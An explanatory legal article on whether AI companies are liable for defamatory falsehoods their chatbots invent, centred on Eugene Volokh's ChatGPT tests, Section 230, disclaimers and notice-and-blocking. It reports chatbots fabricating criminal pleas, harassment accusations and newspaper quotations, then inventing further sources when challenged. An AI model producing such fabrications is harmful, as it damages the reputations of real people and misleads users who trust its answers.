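# Large libel models: liability for defamatory statements made up by chatbots

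## What is the problem, and what must a libel plaintiff prove?

"Large libel models" is the law professor Eugene Volokh's name for a legal problem with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs sometimes generate false statements about real people and businesses and present them as fact, an error that computer scientists call hallucination. A hallucination may be defamation, which in US law is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or business that is communicated to someone else and damages the subject's reputation. Libel is written defamation. The dispute is over whether the company that makes the program must pay for the damage.

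Volokh, who taught law at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to the question through tests he ran in March 2023. He published the first as *Large Libel Models* on his legal blog, the Volokh Conspiracy. He had asked ChatGPT, "What was [R.R.] accused of?", using the man's full name in place of the initials. Volokh and a coauthor had publicly accused R.R. of arranging a scheme to obtain court orders by fraud to hide online criticism of his clients. ChatGPT roughly described that accusation, but added that R.R. had pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and had received three years of probation and a fine. Volokh could find no record of any prosecution or plea.

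When Volokh asked for the source, ChatGPT changed the year of the plea to 2018 and added a count of aggravated identity theft. When he asked for quotations, it generated one each attributed to the Guardian, Reuters and the Washington Post, and then a longer passage from the supposed Reuters story that gave R.R.'s age and a sentencing date. A later answer included a federal indictment in Arizona and a named codefendant. Volokh searched for the quotations and found none of them.

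He first attributed these answers to GPT-4, then the newest model, but later corrected this to the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had the same fault. When he asked it for newspaper articles about at least six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of the six entries appeared to be wholly false. One described a ten-month prison sentence for tax fraud and included a quotation attributed to a US attorney.

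At the end of the month he asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotations. Three of the five answers appeared to be false, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023). One was a claim, attributed to a Washington Post article of March 21, 2018, that a former Georgetown student had accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor and frequent media commentator, of making sexual comments and trying to touch her on a class trip to Alaska. Turley (2023) listed the errors in *Defamed by ChatGPT*. He has never taught at Georgetown or taken students on a trip of any kind, nobody has accused him of harassment, and the article does not exist.

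A handful of prompts, most of them about misconduct, are not enough to show how often this happens. Volokh found that the same question could produce different answers for different people, and he withdrew one additional result because his earlier searches might have influenced it. But he never asked for invented accusations, and an ordinary user could have typed any of his questions.

### Why a language model invents a guilty plea

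A language model learns from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow which, and uses this to generate answers. This works well where the text has regular patterns, as in spelling, but badly for facts that can't be inferred from anything else, such as birthdays. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should be expected to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Whether a little-known person has a criminal record is presumably the same kind of fact.

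Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and developers train their models to score well.

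Volokh gave a simpler explanation for the invented quotations in a podcast with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, *Scaling Laws* (2025). The program treated a quotation mark as just another token, a unit of text to predict, and nothing in the system checked whether anyone had written the words that followed. By then Volokh was seeing fewer false quotations, though still some. Models have continued to hallucinate since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual recall and hallucination, the most accurate model in late 2026 was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% accuracy. The benchmark covers economically relevant fields, so it is only indirect evidence about false statements concerning individuals.

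### What Volokh claims

By March 25, 2023, Volokh had what he called a "very rough draft" of an article, and in *Zoom Workshopping Large Libel Models?* he invited lawyers and computer scientists to criticise it. The finished version, *Large Libel Models?* (2023), appeared that August in the Journal of Free Speech Law. In it, he considers whether the creators of AI programs should be liable for defamation for what their programs output.

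Volokh argues that AI companies can sometimes be liable under existing US law for defamatory statements their chatbots make up. He sees two routes to liability. A company that was notified of a specific false output and refused to act might meet even the strictest standard of fault in libel law. Where the law requires only negligence, a plaintiff might argue that the company designed its program negligently. Volokh also rejects several possible defenses, most importantly Section 230, the 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides.

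He hedges a good deal. In the abstract, he argues "tentatively" that the strict standard "might" be met, discusses the "possibility" of negligence liability, and offers "similarly tentative thoughts" about claims other than libel. He concedes that liability could be costly, since lay judges and juries would have to decide which software designs are feasible, and he devotes one part of the article to arguments for changing the law. He is more confident about some elements of a libel claim, especially publication, than about fault.

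### Statement, subject and publication

A libel plaintiff must first point to a false assertion of fact. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* quotes the test that Volokh applies, which is whether the words "would reasonably appear to state or imply assertions of objective fact". Obvious jokes fail this test. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) recounts that the preacher Jerry Falwell lost a libel claim over a magazine parody about drunkenness and incest because the jury concluded that no reasonable reader would take it as fact. Fiction also fails, and opinions generally do. In a podcast for the Technology Policy Institute, *Large Libel Models* (2023), Volokh imagined a user who tells ChatGPT to make up an accusation against a named man. There is no libel in that case, because the user knows that the accusation is false. But a user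 who asks whether the man has committed any crimes wants information and will read the answer that way. In Volokh's view, a general warning that the program can make mistakes does not change that.

The statement must also be about the plaintiff, who can be a living person or an organisation, and it must be serious enough to threaten their reputation. A claim that someone pleaded guilty to a felony is clearly serious enough.

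In libel law, publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject. Volokh discusses this element in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a section of his draft posted on the Volokh Conspiracy. He relies on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which requires only communication "to one other than the person defamed". The rule covers personal letters, telephone calls and comments on a former employee's job record. One classic libel was a letter accusing the recipient's future spouse of misconduct.

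A letter counts as published even if it has only one reader, as the examples above show. This answers most of an objection from some of Volokh's readers, who had argued that a chatbot does not publish anything because each answer goes to a single user and the wording varies between users. The objection is stronger against two related claims, false light and disclosure of private facts, which require that a statement reach the public at large or something close to it. Even there, Volokh argues, similar answers to many users at different times could be enough, just as a web page reaches its readers one by one.

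Under this definition, ChatGPT's account of the guilty plea met the publication requirement as soon as Volokh read it. If R.R. had typed the question himself and shown the answer to nobody, there would have been no publication, because a statement read only by its subject cannot damage his reputation. A plaintiff in that position would have to find someone else who had read the statement, perhaps by demanding the company's logs of users' questions.

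### Fault and damages

What a plaintiff must prove for the two remaining elements, fault and harm, depends on who is suing and what the statement is about. The fault rules are an awkward fit for chatbots because they presuppose "a real human speaker with a real human state of mind", as the law professor RonNell Andersen Jones told Joel Simon for *Can AI be sued for defamation?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024). Volokh proposes looking at what the people at the company knew and did.

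In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court held that a public official suing for libel must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Actual malice does not require ill will. The justices worried that publishers who feared liability for honest mistakes would also hold back true reports, and three of the nine would have limited libel law further. The Court later extended the rule to public figures. In July 2025 Volokh still described Sullivan as good precedent.

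Under Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), private figures have less to prove. When the subject is a matter of public concern, they must prove at least negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person or company would take. For matters of private concern, the key case is Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), over a credit report that wrongly listed a building contractor as bankrupt. Volokh thinks the law after that decision may allow strict liability, meaning liability without fault. He adds in the draft section *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that almost all states require negligence anyway.

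The damages available depend on the same categories. Most states allow a libel suit without proof of specific financial loss, as Volokh explains in *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications*, also part of the draft. The jury may then award presumed damages, on the theory that reputational harm is often real but hard to trace. Under the First Amendment, however, private figures who sue over a matter of public concern and can prove only negligence cannot recover presumed damages. They must show actual harm, such as lost income or emotional distress that followed from the damage to their reputation.

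| Who sues, and over what | Fault to prove | Damages available |
|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure, matter of public concern | Actual malice | Proven and presumed, possibly punitive |
| Private figure, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Proven harm only, unless the plaintiff also shows actual malice |
| Private figure, matter of private concern | Negligence in almost all states | Proven and presumed, possibly punitive |

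John Goldberg, a tort scholar who reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell, notes that a March 2023 draft of the next Restatement would replace presumed damages with nominal damages, a token sum. In most states, proven damages can include harm caused when others repeat the statement, if the speaker could reasonably have foreseen the repetition. Chatbots have already repeated one another's errors. When The Washington Post put Volokh's harassment question to Microsoft's Bing, the answer included the false claim about Turley and cited, among its sources, the column in which Turley had denied it.

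### The same sentence about two people

If R.R. sues over ChatGPT's false statement that he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, the first dispute will be over whether he is a public figure. Simon calls him one, Volokh's original post does not use the term, and a court would have to decide. If he is a public figure, he must prove actual malice. Presumably nobody at OpenAI knew about the false statement when ChatGPT first generated it, so a claim over that first answer would fail however carelessly the company had designed the program. He has a stronger case if he tells the company that the statement is false and it does nothing. If he proved actual malice on that basis, he would not have to show that he had lost any clients.

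Now suppose the man is an unknown job applicant, and an employer reads the sentence and hires someone else. He needs to prove only negligence, and he can point to the lost job as his harm. He may not even need to prove harm, because many courts, Volokh says, treat accusations of low-profile crimes as matters of private concern, and a jury can presume damages in such cases. The employer has done nothing unlawful by believing a false report, so the applicant's claim would be against the AI company.

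Goldberg agrees that an applicant who can prove such a rejection has a strong claim. He contrasts the applicant with a private person who hears from a friend that a certain query produces a defamatory answer, but does not know which neighbours or colleagues, if any, have seen it. That person would struggle to prove causation and damages even with clear evidence of fault. Many plaintiffs are likely to be in this position because, as Volokh concedes, people often do not know about the opportunities they have lost.

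## Do Section 230, disclaimers or the user's duty to check shield the company?

Even the job applicant with a strong libel claim would lose if the law gave AI companies immunity. Volokh considers three grounds for protecting them: Section 230, the warnings companies attach to their chatbots, and the idea that users should treat an answer as a starting point and check it. He rejects all three, though he has some sympathy for the last.

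### What Section 230 covers

Section 230 forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If somebody posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue that person but not Facebook. The word "another" matters for chatbots because the statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. A company that is even partly responsible for creating a statement is therefore a content provider itself and has no immunity for that statement.

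Courts decide whether a company is partly responsible for content by asking whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The case usually cited is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), about a roommate-matching website. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect the site for making users disclose legally protected characteristics in a drop-down menu, but did protect it for what users chose to write in an "additional comments" box.

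Volokh applies this test in a draft section of his article, *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*. He argues that a program has materially contributed to a libel if it produces an accusation from text that contains no such accusation. He could find no source for R.R.'s supposed guilty plea, so apparently only ChatGPT had provided it.

Volokh argues that Section 230 does not protect a new accusation just because a language model assembled it from other people's words, since people also rearrange others' words. A blogger who copies a whole defamatory post from another site is immune, but one who assembles a new accusation from single words found on many web pages is not.

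He also argues that immunity would make little sense here. Readers attribute a blog post to the blogger, not to the search engine that led them to it, but they trust a chatbot's answer as much as they trust the chatbot. Section 230 normally leaves the victim someone to sue, at least in theory, but it would leave nobody if it covered invented statements.

Many others read the statute the same way. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, predicted in Lawfare in 2023 that courts would treat ChatGPT as an information content provider. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, has said it will not be a defense for content that ChatGPT creates. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, though not in a ruling. The defamation lawyer Krista Baughman (2026) wrote in *Defamation by chatbot* that, as of February 2026, no court had explicitly extended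 the immunity to generated output.

### The case for immunity

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the best-known argument for immunity in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She compared chatbots with search engines. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase, a federal appeals court held that Google was immune for the snippets it automatically shows with search results. Another court protected autocomplete, reasoning that a suggested search term only reflects connections that other websites and users have made. Miers argued that ChatGPT's answers also consist entirely of third-party information. She added that ChatGPT, like the comments box on Roommates.com, outputs nothing until a user enters something.

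Her practical worry was that small developers could not afford litigation and that people could bait a chatbot into defaming them in order to sue. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, called her case persuasive.

The comparison with snippets works only if the defamatory text already exists. Google reproduced words from somebody's web page, and Volokh cites the same O'Kroley decision to show how chatbots differ. Miers wrote in the comments under her article that the remixing argument "isn't the strongest" and that she preferred to argue that the user who writes the prompt creates the content. That argument is hard to apply to Volokh's tests, because his question did not mention a guilty plea, whereas a user of the comments box writes every word in it.

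Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, has since changed her position. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes her as saying that AI providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of what their chatbots generate. This puts them outside Section 230. Miers now thinks that generative AI will eventually need an immunity of its own. Technology companies, however, have begun claiming Section 230 immunity in court for their chatbots' output, according to the California Legislature's *CA AR117*, a resolution introduced in the 2025–2026 session.

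Brown, a senior editor at Reason, accepts that Section 230 may not protect AI companies in most cases, but thinks it would be a mistake for Congress to rule out that protection in every case. Her best examples involve users who deliberately get around a program's safeguards. Miers finds it hard to justify holding a company liable when that happens. Brown would let courts decide such cases, because she fears that a blanket exclusion would drive smaller companies out of the market. These arguments don't help a company whose chatbot invents a crime in answer to an ordinary question.

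### Does the design of the program matter?

Two computer scientists and a law professor, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), take an intermediate view in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, arguing that immunity depends on how a system produces its text. A system that only quotes existing pages resembles a search engine and will probably be immune, while one that composes freely from patterns in its training data probably will not be. Many chatbots now fall in between because they retrieve web pages and then paraphrase them. They can add a claim that none of the pages contains, and may make matters worse by appearing to cite a reliable source for it.

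Quoting a source exactly does not always shield the company either. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with the part of a medical website that listed what *not* to do. The system used the website's words but changed their meaning, and Section 230 does not cover false context that the system adds.

They also point out that making a model safer could weaken its developer's immunity. Developers often pay contractors to write or correct sample answers and then train the model on them, which makes the output look more like the company's own speech. A company might therefore lose immunity by training its model to avoid vile material, when it might have kept it by passing that material on word for word. That would discourage services from filtering content, which Congress passed Section 230 partly to encourage. Henderson and colleagues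 would therefore rely on a second part of the statute, which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, to argue that companies should not face more liability for trying to remove falsehoods. The problem is smaller on Volokh's reading, because if a program that assembles new accusations is already a content provider, its maker has little immunity to lose by improving it.

### Four outputs

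An example shows how these views differ. Suppose a newspaper falsely reports that a dentist was convicted of fraud, and a chatbot accurately summarises the article. Under Miers's original argument, Section 230 would protect the company, and Volokh concedes in a footnote that the company may be immune even if the chatbot uses different words. Henderson and colleagues would ask how much of the summary came from the article. If all of it did, the case is close to that of the search snippet, and the dentist can still sue the newspaper.

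Now suppose the article is true, but the chatbot attributes the conviction to a different dentist with the same name. Every detail has a source, which helps the company somewhat. But no source accused the second dentist, and that accusation is the defamatory part, so both Volokh's test and the rule about false context count against immunity. A Munich court has already dealt with this kind of error. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, had mixed up two Munich publishers with other, disreputable companies. The court treated the overview as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction, according to a July 2026 post in Techdirt's *liability* section. It applied German law, so its ruling is not precedent for Section 230.

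Section 230 immunity is easiest to reject when the chatbot wholly invents a conviction, as it did with R.R. Volokh would deny immunity, and so would Henderson and colleagues if the system had composed the claim itself. Only the argument that the user creates the content by prompting the system would protect the company.

Section 230 is harder to apply when the user asked for the falsehood. Henderson and colleagues compare several prompts about a man they call Brian Lee. A request for a story about a robbery by someone of that name is like Volokh's example of the made-up accusation. There is no libel, so the company doesn't need Section 230 to win, though a user who passes the story on as fact may be liable. But a user might instead ask for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a certain night. That user may want fiction, or may believe the accusation and want evidence.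 The company has a better claim to immunity for repeating what the user typed than for a witness the program made up.

In First Amendment Watch's interview *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*, Volokh said that a user who knows an accusation is false, uses leading questions to get a chatbot to elaborate on it and publishes the result could be liable for libel. He expected suits against such users to be much rarer than suits against the companies.

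### Proposals to change the law

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, proposed a compromise in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). AI companies would normally have Section 230 immunity, and would lose it for a particular statement only if all five of these conditions were met:

- the model made up a specific factual claim that has no traceable source
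- the user did not ask for the claim or suggest it
- the company received a notice giving the exact prompt and output, and explaining why the claim is false
- the person concerned suffered actual harm
- the company then failed to act within a reasonable time

A faithful summary and a falsehood that the user requested would both remain protected. It is less clear whether a mix-up would be, since the claim can be traced to a source about someone else. Purnell argues that the notice requirement would give companies a chance to correct errors and discourage people from engineering lawsuits.

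Purnell credits Volokh's article with much of this, and presents it as a possible way of applying existing law. But it would protect companies far more than Volokh's reading does. The unknown job applicant would recover nothing if the employer had seen the false conviction before anyone complained about it, no matter how carelessly the program was designed. The operative sentence of Section 230 also doesn't mention notice or harm. Purnell would prefer a statute that settled the rule without constant litigation, so Congress would probably have to write one.

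Most of the relevant bills in Congress would narrow or end Section 230 immunity. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed to exclude generative AI from Section 230, the blanket exclusion that Brown opposes. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill in December 2025 to end the immunity altogether after two years, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*. A broad Senate bill on AI would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on changing the statute, covered in Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

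None of these bills appears to have become law by late 2026. In August of that year, Mike Masnick still wrote of "talk" of reform or repeal in a post in Techdirt's *section 230* archive. The post was about a new appeals court ruling that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick considers this a serious loss because the statute's main value was that it ended weak cases early. If he is right, Section 230 now gives less protection even to the companies it covers.

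Congress could still decide to protect AI companies. John Goldberg, in his Jotwell review, thought this might follow "a few court decisions imposing or even portending significant liability", since a hint of liability in 1995 had been enough to produce Section 230. At least one decision may now qualify, since Google failed in July 2026 to end a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

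### Disclaimers

Chatbots usually come with a warning. In 2023 Google warned users that Bard "may display inaccurate or offensive information". A company might argue that anyone who keeps using the program has accepted the risk. Volokh replies that users can give up only their own rights. R.R. did not agree to anything when Volokh typed R.R.'s name into ChatGPT, so Volokh's acceptance of the terms cannot prevent R.R. from suing.

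A company could also argue that nobody would take the answer as a statement of fact after such a warning, but libel law has long held people liable for statements they admit may be wrong. Someone who repeats a damaging rumour is generally liable even if they call it a rumour and, according to the Restatement, even if they add that they do not believe it. A newspaper could not accuse a named man of child abuse and escape liability by printing a front-page notice that some of its stories may be inaccurate.

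There are narrow exceptions. Some courts protect neutral reports of serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. A person may also warn a friend about a rumour that the friend's employee is a thief. Volokh argues that these exceptions would be unnecessary if admitting doubt were enough to avoid liability.

A "fiction" label is different, since readers can take it to mean that the text makes no factual claim. AI companies do not put one on ordinary answers, because they advertise their programs as useful sources of information and the label would be bad for business.

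The law professor Orin Kerr disagreed with Volokh in *Are AI Program Outputs Reasonably Perceived as Factual?*, also on the Volokh Conspiracy. He argued that the test should depend on what people familiar with the service would think rather than on the company's business model. In January 2023 Kerr had asked ChatGPT for his own biography. The biography was well written but wrongly gave him a degree from Yale Law School, a clerkship with a judge he had never clerked for and a post as an appellate lawyer at the Justice Department. Kerr thought five minutes with the program would show anyone that its output was unreliable.

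But Kerr noticed the mistakes because he knows his own career, and a patient asking about an unfamiliar doctor could not do the same. Volokh's reply, *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk of Error*, relies partly on the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users who get correct answers on subjects they know will start to trust the model on others. He adds that a reasonable reader need not understand how the program works or have tested it. Kerr was also describing a program from early 2023, and his argument gets weaker as obvious errors become rarer.

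Even professionals have ignored the warnings. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca (2023) were sanctioned for citing nonexistent cases from ChatGPT in a court filing. Henderson and colleagues, who mention the case, conclude that a disclaimer protects the company only if it makes the user understand that the output is untrue. A disclaimer might also increase the risk for users who repeat the statement, since they have been told it may be false.

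Disclaimers can still help a company in a particular case. A Georgia judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings in Walters v. OpenAI (2025). Goldberg, who otherwise agrees with Volokh here, thinks a prominent instruction to verify answers could make judges and some juries doubt that the false statement caused any harm.

### The user's duty to check

In *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh sets out what he calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity, that a chatbot's answer is a "first stab" at research, which the user should then investigate further. The law already protects some preliminary information in this way. A person who suspects that a neighbour is beating his children can tell the police without fear of a libel suit over an honest mistake, because it is the police's job to check. On this view, if users have a similar responsibility, a company should be free to give them leads that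 may turn out to be wrong.

Some of Volokh's readers blamed gullible users for believing invented quotations. In *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties* he answers them with an imaginary gossip paper, the Daily Tattler. The paper carelessly reports a rumour that a doctor has a conviction for child molestation, and falsely names the Miami Herald as its source. Some patients believe the story and leave. Perhaps they should have checked the Herald's archives, but the doctor cannot sue them for being gullible. The doctor can sue the Tattler, which cannot defend itself by blaming its readers for trusting it. Under libel law, readers should recognise an obvious parody, but they don't have to verify what reasonably looks like a factual claim.

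This comparison shows how existing law treats careless readers, but the "first stab" argument is mainly about whether to create a new immunity. Volokh's answer depends on how people behave. He imagines that a search for a Dr. Jane Schmane regularly produces a false quotation about malpractice. A prospective patient has little reason to investigate, because there are plenty of other doctors, but together the patients who move on could ruin her practice. An employer with many applications has similarly little reason to check. Volokh expects more users to stop at the first answer as the programs become more reliable. This is plausible, but he cites no study of how often users check.

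The comparison with reports to the authorities is also weak because the law usually provides safeguards when it gives a complaint complete protection. The authorities can punish deliberate lies, officials can strike improper statements from the record, and the accused can respond at a hearing. More limited privileges cover only certain audiences and purposes. Dr. Schmane has none of these protections and would probably never learn why the patients stayed away.

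Volokh accepts that chatbots are useful despite their errors, and that companies may restrict them too much if they cannot predict what a jury will consider negligent. But he opposes immunity for harm that the company could have avoided with a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible and safer version of the program.

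## When is the company at fault for what its program invents?

A libel case usually depends on what the defendant knew, suspected or failed to check. If a newspaper prints a false accusation, the plaintiff's lawyers can question the reporter and the editor. But a program has no state of mind, and nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentence saying that R.R. had pleaded guilty. Any fault must lie with the people who run the company. They may have let the program repeat a falsehood they knew about, or they may have designed it carelessly.

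### Actual malice before and after a complaint

Volokh thinks a company will rarely have actual malice when it designs a chatbot. Its developers know the program will generate some false statements about people, but they don't know which ones. John Goldberg, in his Jotwell review, takes Volokh to mean that this general awareness is not enough to show actual malice. Newspapers also know they will print some errors every year, and nobody treats each error as reckless for that reason.

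Evidence that the training data contained the truth about R.R. would not help him. In Sullivan, the New York Times had articles in its files that contradicted the advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove that the people responsible for publishing the advertisement knew it was false.

A complaint can supply that knowledge. In a draft section on the Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh proposes what he calls notice-and-blocking, meaning that a company told of a specific false output must take reasonable steps to stop its program from repeating it. In R.R.'s case it would work like this:

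1. R.R. tells the company that the newspapers never printed the quotations ChatGPT attributes to them, and that there is no record of any federal prosecution.
2. An employee checks this with a Google search and a search of Lexis/Nexis, a database of news and legal documents.
3. The company adds the claim about the guilty plea to a table of assertions that the program must not output.
4. From then on, a filter compares each answer with the table and removes the barred assertion before the user sees it.

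The company would write the filter once and add an entry for each valid complaint. It would not have to change the language model itself. If it did nothing and ChatGPT repeated the claim, Volokh argues, the company would be publishing a statement it knew was false, or at least probably false. The company could avoid liability on this ground by taking reasonable steps to block the claim.

In the published article, Volokh loosely compares this to the notice-and-takedown system under US copyright law, in which websites remove infringing copies after a complaint. Blocking is technically harder because a website can delete a particular file, but a chatbot may generate the same accusation again in different words.

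### The reporter and the bookstore

Volokh does not think the expense of checking complaints excuses a company from doing so. He imagines a New York Times reporter who calls R.R. about a story, and R.R. says he never pleaded guilty to anything. If the reporter ignores this and publishes, that is "textbook" reckless disregard. Volokh relies on Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), in which a candidate for judge had given a newspaper access to tapes that supported his side of the story. Nobody at the paper listened to them, and the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth could be actual malice.

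Under the same decision, the press need not believe a denial merely because it is vehement, so a complaint that says only "this is a lie" may not be enough. R.R. would do better to identify the supposed Reuters story and point out that Reuters never published it, which the company can check in minutes.

A company might argue that it isn't communicating the accusation, since no employee wrote or edited it. Volokh replies that bookstores and newsstands don't write what they sell either, yet they are liable if they know or have reason to know that it is defamatory. Several courts have applied a similar rule to property owners who were told that others had posted defamatory material on their premises, though an Ohio court declined to. Volokh thinks AI companies should be at least as liable as bookstores, because they create the programs and can change them. This comparison answers the company's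 argument, but it doesn't prove actual malice, because "reason to know" is a lower standard.

Volokh makes an exception for genuine disputes. If a chatbot accurately repeats an accusation from a credible source and the accused person denies it, Volokh is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate. R.R. could therefore demand that OpenAI block the invented guilty plea, but probably not an accurate summary of what Volokh and his coauthor had publicly accused him of.

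### The names ChatGPT would not print

The main practical objection to notice-and-blocking is that a narrow filter will miss the same accusation in new words, and a broad one will also remove harmless mentions of the person. Volokh accepts this but asks companies only to take reasonable steps. He would make the company prove that even these are impossible, and doubts that the makers of a program that does well on the bar exam could prove this. He isn't worried about users who deliberately evade the filter, because there will be few of them and they will probably know that the results are unreliable.

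OpenAI has used a much cruder filter. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue because ChatGPT had falsely stated that he had been imprisoned for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had given it. By mid-2023, ChatGPT would not print his name at all.

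In late November 2024, users noticed that the name "David Mayer" also made ChatGPT stop with an error message. They soon found others, including Jonathan Turley, the law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to sexual harassment, and Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor. Zittrain asked OpenAI for an explanation and described the answer in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Possibilities & Perils in the Digital Space* (2025). The company told him it blocked a very small number of names, either because of privacy requests or to prevent persistent hallucinations. "David Mayer" was on the list by mistake. The filter was a patch from early 2023. Zittrain had never complained, but someone had apparently spot-checked ChatGPT's statements about several professors and found errors about him.

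OpenAI would not explain the other names individually, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* disputes Ars Technica's claim to know why they were there. Still, the episode is good evidence that a company can act quickly on a complaint. It also illustrates both halves of the objection. ChatGPT would discuss Zittrain if the user included his middle initial, and the filter did not cover the separate interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models. The filter also suppressed true statements along with false ones. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a student named David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Turley complained of being "effectively erased by the program" after he had reported its error, according to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*.

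Techdirt regards such blocks as a cheap way to avoid nuisance threats, but one that cannot work on a large scale. It would instead hold users liable if they publish an answer without checking it. That would not help someone whose prospective employer believes a false answer and tells nobody. Volokh's proposal is more precise than OpenAI's filter because it would block a particular claim about a person rather than the person's name. In December 2024, OpenAI told Zittrain that it still planned to build something more refined.

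### Negligent design

Private figures who need to prove only negligence may not have to complain first. Volokh imagines a background-check website called CheckBKG that sometimes attributes convictions to the wrong person and makes up quotations from court records. Its owner might be liable even for the first false report about someone if the owner carelessly chose an algorithm that routinely invents quotations when a safer one was available.

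Volokh bases this on the law of product design. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The plaintiff would have to say what the company should have done differently. Volokh suggests several possible precautions in the Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*:

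- check that a quotation exists in the training data before showing it to the user
- if that isn't feasible, stop using quotation marks except in fiction and hypotheticals, because they suggest that the words are real
- automatically recheck any answer that seems to accuse someone of misconduct

The idea of rechecking came from another of Volokh's tests, in which he asked GPT-4 for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. One entry named a real professor and described accusations of plagiarism, while noting that he had not been convicted. When Volokh asked for more detail, GPT-4 answered that there had been no such accusations. Someone who asked only the first question would have seen only the false answer. Since a follow-up question can expose an error, perhaps a reasonable company would build that check into its program.

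A jury could also consider whether the company had thought about the risk at all. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discusses hate speech, self-harm and the planning of attacks, but Volokh found no mention of libel, defamation or reputation. He cites a 2007 California product liability case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury counted as evidence of a defective design.

Volokh doesn't claim that all these arguments would succeed. A court might find that a precaution was technically infeasible or would make the program much less useful.

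### Are the precautions feasible?

Rechecking looks more practical now than it did in 2023. By the end of 2024, Zittrain wrote that models sometimes prompted themselves or another model to double-check facts before answering. Dropping quotation marks has become harder to justify. Volokh suggested it when most of the quotations in many of his tests were false, but he has since noticed fewer false ones, and users would lose more if the program stopped providing accurate quotations.

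The most direct recent evidence comes from *Apertus 1.5* (2026), in which the developers of an open model tested whether it would give false and damaging claims to someone looking for information about a private person. One test used a two-stage prompt that assumed a nonexistent lawsuit. The model almost always rejected the assumption, except in a language with little available training text. Another test checked whether the model would generate a partly wrong biography that identified a real private person. It usually refused, and most of the remaining answers carried disclaimers or could not reasonably be linked to a real person.

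These results suggest that developers can test for defamation before release and prevent much of it, though *Apertus 1.5* gives no percentages. A model that refuses to discuss private people will also withhold accurate information about them. The developers knew about the weakness in one language and released the model anyway because it did better than other common open models. In a lawsuit, the company could use such a record as evidence that it had taken care, but the same record could help a plaintiff show that the harm was foreseeable.

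Notice-and-blocking would be harder for an open model, because the developer cannot add a filter to copies that other people run on their own computers.

Evidence from legal research also shows improvement, though it is more about court cases than accusations against individuals. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which chatbots hallucinated in 58% to 88% of answers about federal cases. Models have improved greatly since then, but prominent law firms were still filing documents with hallucinations in April 2026. None of this shows how often current chatbots invent crimes for named people, which a jury would want to know when deciding whether a safer design was available.

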